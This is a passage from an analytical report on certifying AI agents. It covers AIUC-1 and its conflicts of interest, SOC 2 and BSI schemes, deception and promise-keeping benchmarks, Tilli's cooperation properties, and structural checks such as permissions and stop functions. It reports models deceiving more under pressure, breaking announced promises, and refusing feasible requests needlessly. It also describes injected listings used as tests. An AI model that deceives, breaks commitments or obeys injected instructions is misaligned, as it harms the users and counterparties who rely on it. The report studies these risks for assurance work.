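A company can also change its agent between tests. AIUC-1 requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval and to test those changes internally before release. If the retailer switches to a new model the week after an outside test, the new version could go nearly three months without an independent test. For financial institutions, AIUC recommends the stricter practice of reassessing an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or permissions change materially.

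### The dispute over AIUC's incentives

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

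AIUC has a further conflict of interest because it advises the companies it tests. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes an assessment of four to eight weeks, in which AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's controls and help to close them. AIUC then tests the agent, and an outside auditor completes the audit. A customer that fails after following AIUC's advice may blame the advice. Schellman, the first firm to become an AIUC-1 auditor, stresses that it does not advise the companies it audits.

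AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them an opposing incentive, since losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He compared certification to airbags, which earn a driver a better rate on car insurance, and noted that independent bodies, not Toyota, carry out crash tests. The comparison supports separating the tester from the manufacturer, which AIUC-1 does, but the critics want the tester separated from the business that profits when an agent passes.

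Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, while a partner insurer issues them and pays the claims. This makes the reply weaker than if AIUC paid them itself. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on the size of the losses.

Suppose, for illustration, that AIUC earns 30,000 dollars for certifying an agent, and that passing it too leniently adds 60,000 dollars to the expected claims. If AIUC paid those claims, leniency would cost it twice what it earned. If a partner pays them, and AIUC's commission falls by ten cents for every dollar of claims, AIUC loses 6,000 dollars in commission and still makes a profit. The partner then has more reason than AIUC to want strict tests. It could demand them, or stop working with AIUC if claims ran high, so AIUC still has some incentive to be strict.

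That discipline applies only to insured agents. AIUC sells certification and insurance separately, so a company can buy certification alone. An uninsured agent that causes harm may damage AIUC's reputation but does not affect its commission. Even when an agent is insured, the insurer can accept a high risk if it charges a matching premium. It mainly wants accurate tests, which help buyers only if they can see the results or the premium.

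The type of harm matters too. Goldman's examples of what a policy might cover are a sales agent that exposes personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax rules. In both cases someone suffers a loss, notices it and can make a claim. Insurance does little to discourage several other kinds of harm:

- Harm that the victim cannot detect, such as bias in a hiring tool.
- Small losses spread over many people. If an agent wastes ten minutes of each customer's time, hardly any of them will sue.
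- Harm that benefits the policyholder, such as collusion between sellers' agents.
- Harm too large for any policy. Damage from a weapon of mass destruction could far exceed the policy's limit, and the insurer's liability would stop there.

AIUC's reply is therefore reasonable for insured agents and ordinary commercial accidents, but weak for other cases. It is weakest for catastrophic misuse, where AIUC-1 also relies on the model developer's own test results.

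AIUC acknowledges some of this in its response to the Financial Stability Board, where it disclosed its commercial interest and wrote that certification neither guarantees safety nor relieves a bank of responsibility. It added that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of companies rely on one library of tests, an attack missing from that library may work against many of their agents at once.

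### New schemes from accountants and BSI

On 19 October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they presented as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, as The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) explains. The AICPA governs SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's general controls, such as who can log in to its servers. Many business customers already ask their suppliers for one.

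The two complement each other because SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents. A retailer's servers may be secure while someone can still talk its agent into paying a false refund. The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established profession. It does not by itself resolve the dispute over incentives, because that would require someone other than AIUC to run the tests or decide whether to grant the certificate. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and has invited comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

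| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | How a company manages its AI | The controls and behaviour of a particular agent | A company's general controls over its services |
| Who does the work | A certifier with outside accreditation | Auditors accredited by AIUC check the controls; AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate | An accounting firm |
| Tests of the AI's behaviour | None built in | Six kinds, at least every three months | None specific to agents |
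| How long the result lasts | Three years, with annual follow-up | 12 months | The report covers a stated date or period |
| What can end it early | The certifier suspends or withdraws it because the company no longer meets the requirements | The company misses the quarterly tests; the consequence of failing one is unclear | Nothing, but the next report may be worse |

Also in October 2026, BSI launched three AI assurance schemes, covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and risk management for products (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These schemes deal more directly with the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A voluntary certificate for biometrics does not replace a notified body's assessment under the EU AI Act. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop AIUC-1, has its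 own scheme for agents, which is still in draft.

### Other agents and useful work

AIUC-1 has several provisions on dealings between agents, nearly all about security. For example, when a retailer's agent contacts a courier's agent, each should verify the other's identity, and their connection should be encrypted. The retailer may also give its agent a verifiable identity, have it sign its messages, and log the tasks it passes to other agents. No requirement covers whether the agent keeps a promise to the courier's agent or takes its turn at a loading bay. The standard lists deception as a harmful output but does not specify whether misleading another agent counts.

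AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that tests of agents include their interactions with other agents, yet none of the six testing requirements in AIUC-1 mentions such interactions. A company can still have them tested, because one requirement covers risks that the company itself has identified. If the retailer listed "agrees on prices with a competitor's agent" among its serious risks, the outside tests would have to cover it. But few companies are likely to volunteer for a test of conduct that might make them money. The requirement also covers only risks, such as collusion, so it offers no reward for cooperation.

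Usefulness gets even less attention. An agent that answered every request with an apology would give no harmful advice, invent no facts and misuse no tools. Some provisions do protect legitimate users. A company should avoid mistaking heavy but honest use for an attack, and it may check how often its filters block harmless messages. The optional quality management system includes performance targets, but no requirement measures how many valid refund requests the agent settles correctly. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer could adopt such a measure as one of its own objectives, and the auditor could then check that the retailer pursues it. Judging by its subject, BSI's scheme for the performance of language models appears to come closest to testing whether a system does its job.

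Certifiers have good reason to concentrate on hidden dangers. The retailer can find out in a week's trial how many refunds an agent settles, but not whether a skilled attacker could empty the retailer's accounts. The courier, by contrast, cannot test the retailer's agent before dealing with it, and learns almost nothing from the retailer's certificate about whether that agent will deal fairly.

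## Which behaviours could a certificate test?

A courier deciding whether to do business with a retailer's AI agent would want to know whether the agent deals fairly. No laboratory can test for "deals fairly", because two testers could interpret the phrase differently and reach opposite results on the same agent. To turn fair dealing into a testable criterion, someone has to name a narrower property, choose the situations to observe it in, decide what to count and set a pass mark.

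### From a desired behaviour to a pass mark

One small part of fair dealing is that an agent should not promise what it cannot do. A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" often has no way to do so, because it runs only when the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, built a test for such promises, which covers most of the route to a criterion:

- Property. An "empty commitment" is a promise to act later that nothing in the agent's tools or settings can carry out.
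- Situations. The agent receives 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, in five setups. One has no tools and another only basic ones. The other three add a scheduler, a memory or a way to hand work to a human.
- Measure. The testers count the replies that fail. A reply fails if it makes an empty promise, reports something as done that the agent has not done, or promises something possible without calling the tool that would make it happen.
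- Pass mark. The researchers set none, because they wanted to compare models. A certifier would have to choose one.

Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, failed in 45.9 per cent of replies when they had no tools and no information about their limits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent, although it was also the judge that graded its own replies. A maximum failure rate of 5 per cent would separate GPT-6.1 Sol from the small models, but an agent that declined every request would also pass. Tang and colleagues therefore always report the failure rate with the share of feasible requests that the agent declined. Both figures were needed to assess one remedy, a card that listed the models' abilities and told them to use the right tool or say no. The card removed most of the failures but caused more needless refusals than the other remedies they tried.

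A test must also measure what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists three kinds of evidence for it. The test should cover the whole property, including the parts that are hard to measure. Its scores should agree with some outside criterion, such as the number of complaints after release. They should also correlate with scores for related traits and not with scores for unrelated ones. A rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that testers should rule out other explanations, such as that the model memorised the answers or merely followed an instruction. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that validity depends on the claim and use at issue. Evidence gathered for one purpose may therefore not serve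 another, so the courier would learn little about bookings from a good test of reminders.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft method for building such tests in August 2026. The method has four stages and ties each test event to the concept it is supposed to measure, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Organisations would use it to design their own evaluations, so two organisations could follow it and still test for different things.

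For some properties, a standard would need to set a maximum as well as a minimum. More skill at arithmetic is always better, but an agent that trusts every stranger will lose money, and one that trusts nobody will make no deals. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models the chance of success on a task as high when the agent's tendency lies within an "ideal band" and falling off on either side. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places tendencies on a scale from −3 to +3. On that scale, a standard might require a purchasing agent's trust in strangers to lie between −1 and +1.

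### What a system can do and what it tends to do

According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried. A propensity is what the model tends to do. A certificate has to specify which of the two it covers, because they need different tests. To test an agent's capability for deception, a tester instructs it to mislead a buyer about a delivery date and checks whether the buyer believes the agent. To test its propensity for deception, the tester gives it an ordinary sales job in which a lie would help and checks whether it lies without being told to.

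A certifier could in principle require that an agent be unable to deceive. For most commercial agents, it is more realistic to require that they rarely deceive, because the abilities that deception takes, such as predicting what someone else will believe, are also useful for explaining and negotiating.

Capability scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave. *DecepEval* (2026) found that Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability when testers gave them an inducement. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise found that general capability was largely unrelated to how safely models behave under pressure.

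Propensities also change with circumstances. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software work with neutral prompts, with the offer of a reward and under pressure. It counted deceptive replies separately from hallucinations and failures of ability. Pressure raised the rate of what it calls active deception from 50 to 68 per cent across all models, and from 2.5 to 55 per cent for GPT-5.5. A certifier who used only neutral prompts would have rated GPT-5.5 as nearly honest. A criterion for deception therefore has to state how much pressure the agent is under.

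*Questionnaire Responses* argues that asking an agent how it would behave does not capture its safety. Realistic tests of behaviour are harder to build than questionnaires. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses the risks of a coding model, says this makes propensities difficult to measure, and it reports only one, the model's tendency to contradict its own knowledge. Demand for such tests may grow, because the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models suggests that developers consider propensities.

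### Tilli's case against simple games

Researchers have often tested cooperation with simple games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A certifier could have an agent play a hundred rounds and count how often it cooperates.

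Cecilia Tilli argues against this approach in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. One of her reasons is that the games are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model may repeat what it has read about them. Another is that small changes in framing can alter the result.

Later experiments support both points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had older Llama and Qwen models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately and the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the researchers disguised the game and renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the same neutral labels, cooperation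 ranged from 0 to 39 per cent. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, found that models given only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma chose the selfish option about 91 per cent of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story also made models more selfish.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several models cooperated more than people did even when the actions were named after colours, so wording does not explain every case. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing, which makes sense because a stranger cannot return a favour later. Several models kept cooperating even when their partners changed.

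Such a result may reflect incompetence, which Tilli sees as a further problem because it can look like cooperation. An agent that has not worked out that it could gain by defecting will seem generous until its owner moves it to a better model. The models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested were weak strategists. In 48 random games, the best model played close to an equilibrium 42 per cent of the time, and the worst never did. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The objection about incompetence should weaken as agents become more capable, as Tilli expects them to. The objections about familiarity and framing will remain, as will the risk that a model recognises the game as a test.

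Harder scenarios would be less familiar, but then a tester could not easily tell a cooperative agent from one that simply reasons well. Tilli therefore proposes to test the properties that cooperation depends on, one at a time and in many different tasks. Her list, which came out of a workshop in 2025, has five groups:

- Basic motives. These include altruism, the readiness to help others at a material cost to oneself. A retailer's agent might pay a courier for an hour's unexpected wait when nothing obliges it to. Spite and impartiality belong here too.
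- Understanding of itself and others. One example is whether the agent can tell who is trustworthy. It might notice that a courier offering half the usual price has no address and no past customers.
- Communication and commitments. This covers whether the agent keeps commitments even at a cost and avoids those it may be unable to keep. It also covers persuasion, threats and deception.
- Norms. The agent may recognise and follow local rules, such as the order of the queue at a loading bay, and may penalise those who break them.
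- Strategy. One example is resistance to exploitation, for instance by a courier that adds a new fee after every agreement. Another is whether the agent looks for changes that benefit someone and harm nobody.

Tilli makes no claim about which of these properties are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it works. The retailer may not want its agent to be altruistic with the retailer's money. Persuasiveness can help an agent settle a dispute, but it can also help it sell somebody insurance they do not need. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a tendency to punish can help or harm cooperation depending on the context. Punishment may deter a courier from cheating, but it may also start a feud over one late delivery. Before a committee could turn the list into a standard, it would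 have to decide how much of each property it wants, and in which agents.

The proposal also requires research to measure how strongly an agent has a property, and research into how that property affects outcomes when agents interact. Research of the second kind has found, for example, that agents share a resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. Without such findings, a certificate could accurately report a property that has no effect on outcomes. Tilli would keep simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with certain properties produce the predicted results.

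She acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define each property, and that an agent may show a property in one group of agents but not in another. Her 2026 workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, therefore adds "interactive properties", which appear only in relation to other agents.

### The agent in its environment

If a property depends on the others an agent interacts with, a certifier cannot assess it by testing the model alone. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue for testing the "agent-in-environment", the agent together with the setting it acts in. They also argue that testers should look at how the agent reaches a result, because different behaviour can earn the same score.

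One example is an agent that handles complaints and is scored on customer satisfaction. Agent A asks questions and finds a solution, while agent B immediately offers a full refund. Both get top marks, but B may teach customers to complain for money. To tell them apart, a tester could vary the difficulty of the complaint and see whether the agent's conduct changes. If it doesn't, the agent is probably following a script.

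Formally, they let M(A) be agent A's score and φ(A) the property of interest, such as its strategy. If two agents A and B have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is an additional measurement, taken from the agents' actions, that differs whenever φ differs.

The main experiment they rely on comes from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Agents based on 17 models chose between two products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. Software altered the pages before the agent saw them, for example by equalising prices or adding "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people made the same kind of choices, but prices and ratings were not equalised for them.

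Averaged over all the cues, every model was more easily swayed than people were. A lower price raised a product's chance of being chosen by 9 percentage points among people and by more than 30 for several models. Preferring a cheaper or better-rated product is often sensible, so the effects of irrelevant cues are more worrying. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product it was shown first by 89 points. Added slogans and offers shifted people's choices by 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 37, but only eight of the 17 models responded to these additions more strongly than people did. The effects on the models were larger when the products had equal prices and ratings, but the researchers did not test people in that condition.

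The experiment supports the argument about environments well. The same model chose differently when either the page or the model's instructions changed. Telling an agent that its user distrusted expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the added text. A model's test result therefore may not hold for a retailer's agent that runs on the same model with different instructions. The study covered only shopping, with two products at a time, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

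Another experiment, in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), compared how people and models decide when they must also choose how much information to gather. Some strategies search for the best option, and others stop at one that is good enough. The models often relied on brittle rules of thumb, and this did not always show in their scores. The position paper has less evidence about agents that deal with one another, since its example is Concordia, a tool for simulating groups of agents, rather than an experimental finding.

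### A worked example: keeping a commitment

Suppose a certifier wants to test whether a retailer's agent keeps its commitments to couriers when breaking them would be profitable. Two studies by overlapping teams show some of what such a test requires.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six games in which each player announces a move and then makes one. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most of their explanations did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. The figure is a weak guide to whether an agent keeps its own word, because the researchers wrote the announcements and told the models to maximise their payout.

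In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote down a private plan and then made their own announcements. The share of announcements they broke varied by game, from 0 to 62 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15 to 97 for GPT-5.2 and from 10 to 99 for Llama 4 Maverick. Some of the broken announcements did no harm. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everybody better off. An agent's earnings also depended on its partners. In the same game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62.

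For the retailer's agent, the certifier could define the property as keeping commitments even when breaking them would save the agent's owner money. The property would cover only commitments that the agent made and understood, that it can still keep, and that the other party has not released it from. The last two conditions excuse an agent whose van has broken down or whose courier has agreed to cancel.

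The agent's task is to arrange deliveries at a reasonable cost. It books a van for Tuesday at 200 dollars. The courier asks for an assurance that the booking is final, because the courier will turn away other work, and the agent answers in its own words. On Monday a rival courier offers to do the job for less. The agent must reply, so it cannot pass the test by overlooking the offer, and it has a working tool for cancelling the first van.

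The certifier varies three things:

- Stakes. The rival's offer would save 5, 50 or 150 dollars.
- Partners. The courier is a regular supplier's agent, a stranger's agent built on a different model, or a human dispatcher.
- Wording. The courier asks "Do you promise?", "Can I count on you?" or "Is that firm?"

These make 27 combinations, and running each one 20 times gives 540 trials. A fuller test would also vary the setting, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does by presenting the same payoffs in business, environmental, social and other situations without naming the game.

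An agent might also cancel because it misunderstood what it agreed to. To check, the tester copies the session just before the agent replies to the rival. The tester then asks the copy what it has promised, to whom, and whether accepting the new offer would break that promise. The original agent never sees these questions, so they cannot remind it of its commitment. If the copy answers wrongly, the trial counts as a misunderstanding, not a breach.

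In further trials, someone tells the agent that it may cancel. The agent should take the cheaper offer if that person is the courier, but not if they are a bystander. An agent could realistically fail the bystander trial, because *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models tended to drop a promise when anyone told them directly that they could.

The pass marks below are illustrative:

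| What the tester counts | Pass mark | Which agent it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable bookings to which the agent commits | At least 90% | One that never breaks a promise because it makes none |
| Promises that it misunderstands | At most 5% | One that is too confused for the test to mean much |
| Understood promises that it keeps, over all trials | At least 95% | One that often breaks its word |
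| The same for each stake, partner and wording separately | At least 90% | One that is reliable only when little is at stake |
| Cheaper offers that it takes after the courier releases it | At least 90% | One that keeps every booking whatever happens |
| Promises that it keeps when a bystander tells it to cancel | At least 95% | One that anybody can talk out of a promise |

Suppose the agent makes a promise in 520 of the 540 trials and misunderstands 20 of those promises. It keeps 480 of the remaining 500, or 96 per cent, which is enough overall. But all 20 breaches occur among the 160 trials in which it could save 150 dollars. It keeps its word in only 87.5 per cent of those trials, so it fails.

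Passing would show that an agent, with its current model, instructions and tools, usually keeps delivery bookings it understands, even when cancelling would save it up to 150 dollars. The courier could rely on this for similar bookings. *When Agents Lie* found that the same model's behaviour varied considerably from game to game, so relying on the result would be less safe for a contract worth 100,000 dollars or for another kind of promise, such as keeping the courier's prices confidential.

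The result also would not show why the agent kept its word. If it was more reliable with the regular supplier than with the stranger, it may have been protecting future business, and might cheat a courier it never expected to meet again. The test does not measure whether the agent should have made the promise in the first place. A seller's agent would show the same property if it promised a competitor to keep prices high and then did so to its own disadvantage.

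## Which features of a system's design could a certificate check?

The delivery test can show that an agent keeps its bookings, but not why. When people take tests, examiners usually fill this gap with assumptions. A driving examiner watches a learner briefly and assumes that someone who passes has a mental picture of the road, understands the rules, notices what other drivers intend and will use some judgement when something unexpected happens. The computer scientist Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an AI system should not get a licence for passing the same test, because nobody can yet make these assumptions about a machine.

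### What a driving test leaves out

Sifakis calls the missing qualities cognitive properties. They concern what an agent knows, how it reasons and how it weighs its goals, and observing its behaviour is generally not enough to establish them. If an agent says that the Earth is flat, an observer cannot tell whether it is lying or ignorant without knowing what it knows. An agent that drives through a red light may not know the rule, or may know it but give priority to arriving early. The certifier of the delivery agent tried to tell such cases apart by questioning a copy of the agent, but the copy's answers are also behaviour, so they are generally not enough either.

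Assumptions about people also keep tests short. A person who can cross a busy junction can almost certainly cross a quiet one, so the examiner need not check. According to Sifakis, simulations have shown that AI driving systems are less consistent and may handle a complex junction but fail at a simpler one. A certifier therefore cannot assume that a system that passes the hard cases will also pass the easy ones.

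His other example is medicine, where he expects that an AI agent could pass final examinations as well as students do. But patients also rely on a doctor's judgement, empathy and ability to explain a decision, and on the law being able to punish a doctor who breaks the rules. Because it makes no sense to jail a machine, he concludes that the organisations that design, deploy and operate it must be accountable for the harm it does.

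The argument is stronger against a new system than against one with a long record. Nobody can inspect a human driver's mental picture of the road either, but examiners trust their assumptions because millions of people have passed similar tests and most then drove acceptably. A driving system could earn similar trust over years on the road, although a single update might change it more than those years would change a person.

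Sifakis proposes building agents around an explicit memory of their goals, norms and knowledge, so that an assessor could look up what information an agent had when it acted. Many current systems have no such memory. Formal proofs about neural networks cover only restricted properties, and reading a model's internal activity during a test gives partial evidence at best.

A certifier can inspect some structural properties of a system, meaning features of how it is built or connected, without settling what an agent knows. Access controls are one example. Sifakis points out that a privacy breach, which people often describe as an ethical failing of the AI, may only mean that the system did not enforce its access controls. Structural properties do not give an agent good judgement, but they can limit the damage from bad judgement and make clear who has to pay for it.

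### Seven features that an assessor can inspect

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare work on an agent's own behaviour to driving lessons, and the systems around agents to traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, list requirements that an agent should meet before an online platform must let it operate a user's account. Together, the papers cover seven features. The checks suggested here for each feature are illustrations.

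The first feature to check is identity, because the other features mean little if nobody can tell which agent acted. Chan and colleagues divide this into two tasks, confirming who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, as a registry links a number plate to a driver. An identifier should belong to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and memory, since two copies of the same model can have different owners and permissions. An assessor could pick twenty past actions, ask the provider to trace each to a responsible person or company, and then try to connect with a forged identifier. Linking agents to their owners makes it harder for an owner to cheat and disappear, or to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which somebody generated music with software, streamed it through multiple fake accounts and defrauded Spotify of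 millions of dollars.

Limits on authorised actions are only as strong as whatever enforces them. If a developer writes "never spend more than 100 dollars" in the agent's instructions, an assessor has to test how often the agent obeys. If the payment system rejects larger sums, the assessor can read the setting and try a payment of 101 dollars. That limit holds even when the agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Zhang and Xu also want users to know which data the agent can reach, for how long, and which actions need a separate confirmation, such as irreversible transfers and changes to security settings. Some organisations would struggle to produce even a list of permissions. Many cannot say how many agents they run or what each may do, according to *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026).

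Logs should record what the user authorised and confirmed, what the agent accessed and did, and when. To check them, an assessor could have the agent buy something from a shop, ask a colleague who knows nothing about the purchase to reconstruct it from the log, and compare the result with the shop's records. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Without a log, a customer may deny ordering something while the agent's provider blames the customer, and the shop cannot tell who is right.

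Assessors need to test a stop function while the agent is in the middle of a task. Under Zhang and Xu's proposal, when a user withdraws permission, the agent's credentials stop working and its pending actions halt, but the user keeps the account. An assessor could withdraw permission, measure how long the agent continues, and look for anything still active, such as a task scheduled for midnight or a second agent that took over part of the work. A stop function limits the damage when an agent malfunctions or an attacker hijacks it, but only if somebody notices. Chan and colleagues therefore combine the means of intervening with a monitoring system, and warn that people may ignore alerts that come too often. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Some services can reverse a payment, but a promise of reversal may make developers and users less careful.

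Rate limits restrict how many requests an agent sends, how many it runs at once and how soon it retries after a failure. An assessor can make a test server return errors and measure how quickly the agent tries again. Without such limits, ten thousand agents looking for the same concert ticket could overload a shop. Limits also reduce the damage from mistakes, because an agent that can place one order a minute makes at most 60 wrong orders if nobody notices for an hour.

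A drill is the best evidence of how a provider handles incidents, short of a real one. For example, the assessor could report a stolen credential on a Sunday night and check whether the provider suspends the agent, finds out what it did and warns the people affected. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, because a company whose agent sends a malicious message cannot see what the message did to another company's agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures and using automated containment that works as fast as the agents do.

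Financial responsibility is easy to document, but the protection it offers can easily be overrated. Zhang and Xu would hold the provider responsible for anything its agent does outside its permissions, for missing logs and for misleading claims about compliance. Providers of high-risk agents might also have to carry insurance or post a bond. The assessor can confirm the bond or read the insurance policy, including its exclusions and maximum payout. This cover protects victims when the provider cannot pay, but only up to its limit.

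### A shopping agent that may compare but not pay

Zhang and Xu say that permission to compare products should not automatically include permission to pay. Suppose a woman wants a washing machine and gives an agent access to her account at an online shop that stores her card details. The agent is allowed to search, read reviews and save a shortlist, but she will pay herself.

The assessor starts with how the agent gets into the account. If it uses her password, it can do whatever she can, including buying with one click, and only its instructions stand in the way. It should fail at this point, however well it behaves in tests. If the shop instead issues the agent a separate access token that covers searching, reading and saving, the payment page will reject it. The assessor then tries to break the arrangement:

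| What the assessor does | Result that passes | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plants a listing that tells the agent to order at once | The shop rejects any attempt to pay, and the log records the attempt | The limit exists only in the agent's instructions |
| Offers a free trial that becomes a subscription, and an auction | The shop rejects the sign-up and the bid | The permission defines "pay" too narrowly |
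| Lets the agent pass the job to an agent that can pay | The second agent gets no more authority over the account than the first | Anyone can get round the limit by delegating |
| Withdraws permission during a search | Access ends within ten seconds, and that night's price check does not run | The user cannot take back control |
| Makes the shop's server return errors | The agent waits longer after each error | Many such agents could overload the shop |

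The assessor also confirms that the shop can see who the agent acts for and which company is responsible for it. Because the agent cannot spend money, the certifier might require little or no insurance. Zhang and Xu want stricter requirements for agents that take action than for those that only handle information, and stricter still if the action is irreversible or expensive. If the developer later lets the agent make purchases, the old certificate should not cover the new version. The user would need to confirm each purchase beforehand, and the provider would need to show that it could compensate her for a wrong one.

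The woman would know from the certificate that the agent cannot spend her money through this account, but not whether the shortlist is any good. Cherep and colleagues found that one model strongly favoured whichever product it was shown first, and an agent with that bias could pass every check in the table. She might then buy the wrong machine herself. A certifier would have to test the agent's recommendations to catch that fault.

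### Easier to restrain and easier to deal with

A shop that cannot tell agents apart may have to block them all when one misbehaves. If each agent has an identifier, the shop can suspend only the one that caused the trouble. Identity and records also give the shop a reason to admit agents, because it knows whom to pursue if something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues compare this to ride-hailing, where identity checks on drivers reassure passengers who would otherwise stay away. They add that if people and agents can choose to deal only with certified agents, developers have an incentive to build in whatever the certificate requires.

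Zhang and Xu would turn the certificate into a right of entry. They define a delegation right as a user's right to have an agent do what the user may already do by hand in an account. Their economic model compares three ways of allocating control:

- The platform decides. It can protect its systems, but it can also shut out an agent after the user and the developer have spent time and money adapting it to the platform. Expecting this, they invest too little.
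- The user decides. Investment recovers, but the developer has too little reason to prevent harm that falls on the platform or on other people, such as congestion or leaked messages.
- Certification decides. The platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may refuse one that has no certificate or breaks the rules.

The third arrangement does best in the simulations, but their values were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so the results do not estimate the rule's effect in practice. The reasoning still bears on whether standards reward isolation. Under this rule, a developer who adds logs and a stop function to an agent gets it into places that could otherwise turn it away, so the safety requirements lead to more dealings between agents and businesses.

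These features would only partly help the courier that wants to know whether a retailer's agent deals fairly. They would show what the agent agreed to and who is responsible for a broken promise, but contracts and a record of past dealings would have to give the agent's owner a reason to keep the promise.

### The FIDO Alliance and the ITU

Two organisations began work in 2026 on standards for some of these features. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association whose standards replace passwords with passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards for agents that act and pay on a user's behalf. Existing systems are designed for a person to log in, so users may have to give an agent their passwords, and a business has no reliable way to check who authorised an action or with what limits. The work covers how a user gives an agent instructions that others can verify, how a service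 confirms that the agent is acting for that user, and how the agent can buy something within the user's limits. Google and Mastercard contributed the initial designs.

FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every agent needs a verifiable identity, every transaction needs limits set by the user, and every action must trace back to a person who can withdraw authority. He compares the present to online shopping before browsers displayed a padlock for secure connections, and to American payment cards before they had chips, when magnetic stripes did nothing to secure individual transactions. He writes that US card fraud losses had passed 16 billion dollars by 2014, and that the industry adopted the chip only then.

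The history supports acting early. It is less clear that missing authorisation holds agents back, since Shikiar also describes agents that already book travel and complete purchases, and he leads an organisation that would write the standard. A verified authorisation also proves only what the user allowed. It could show that the woman let her agent spend up to 600 dollars on a washing machine, but not that the agent chose a sensible one.

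EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

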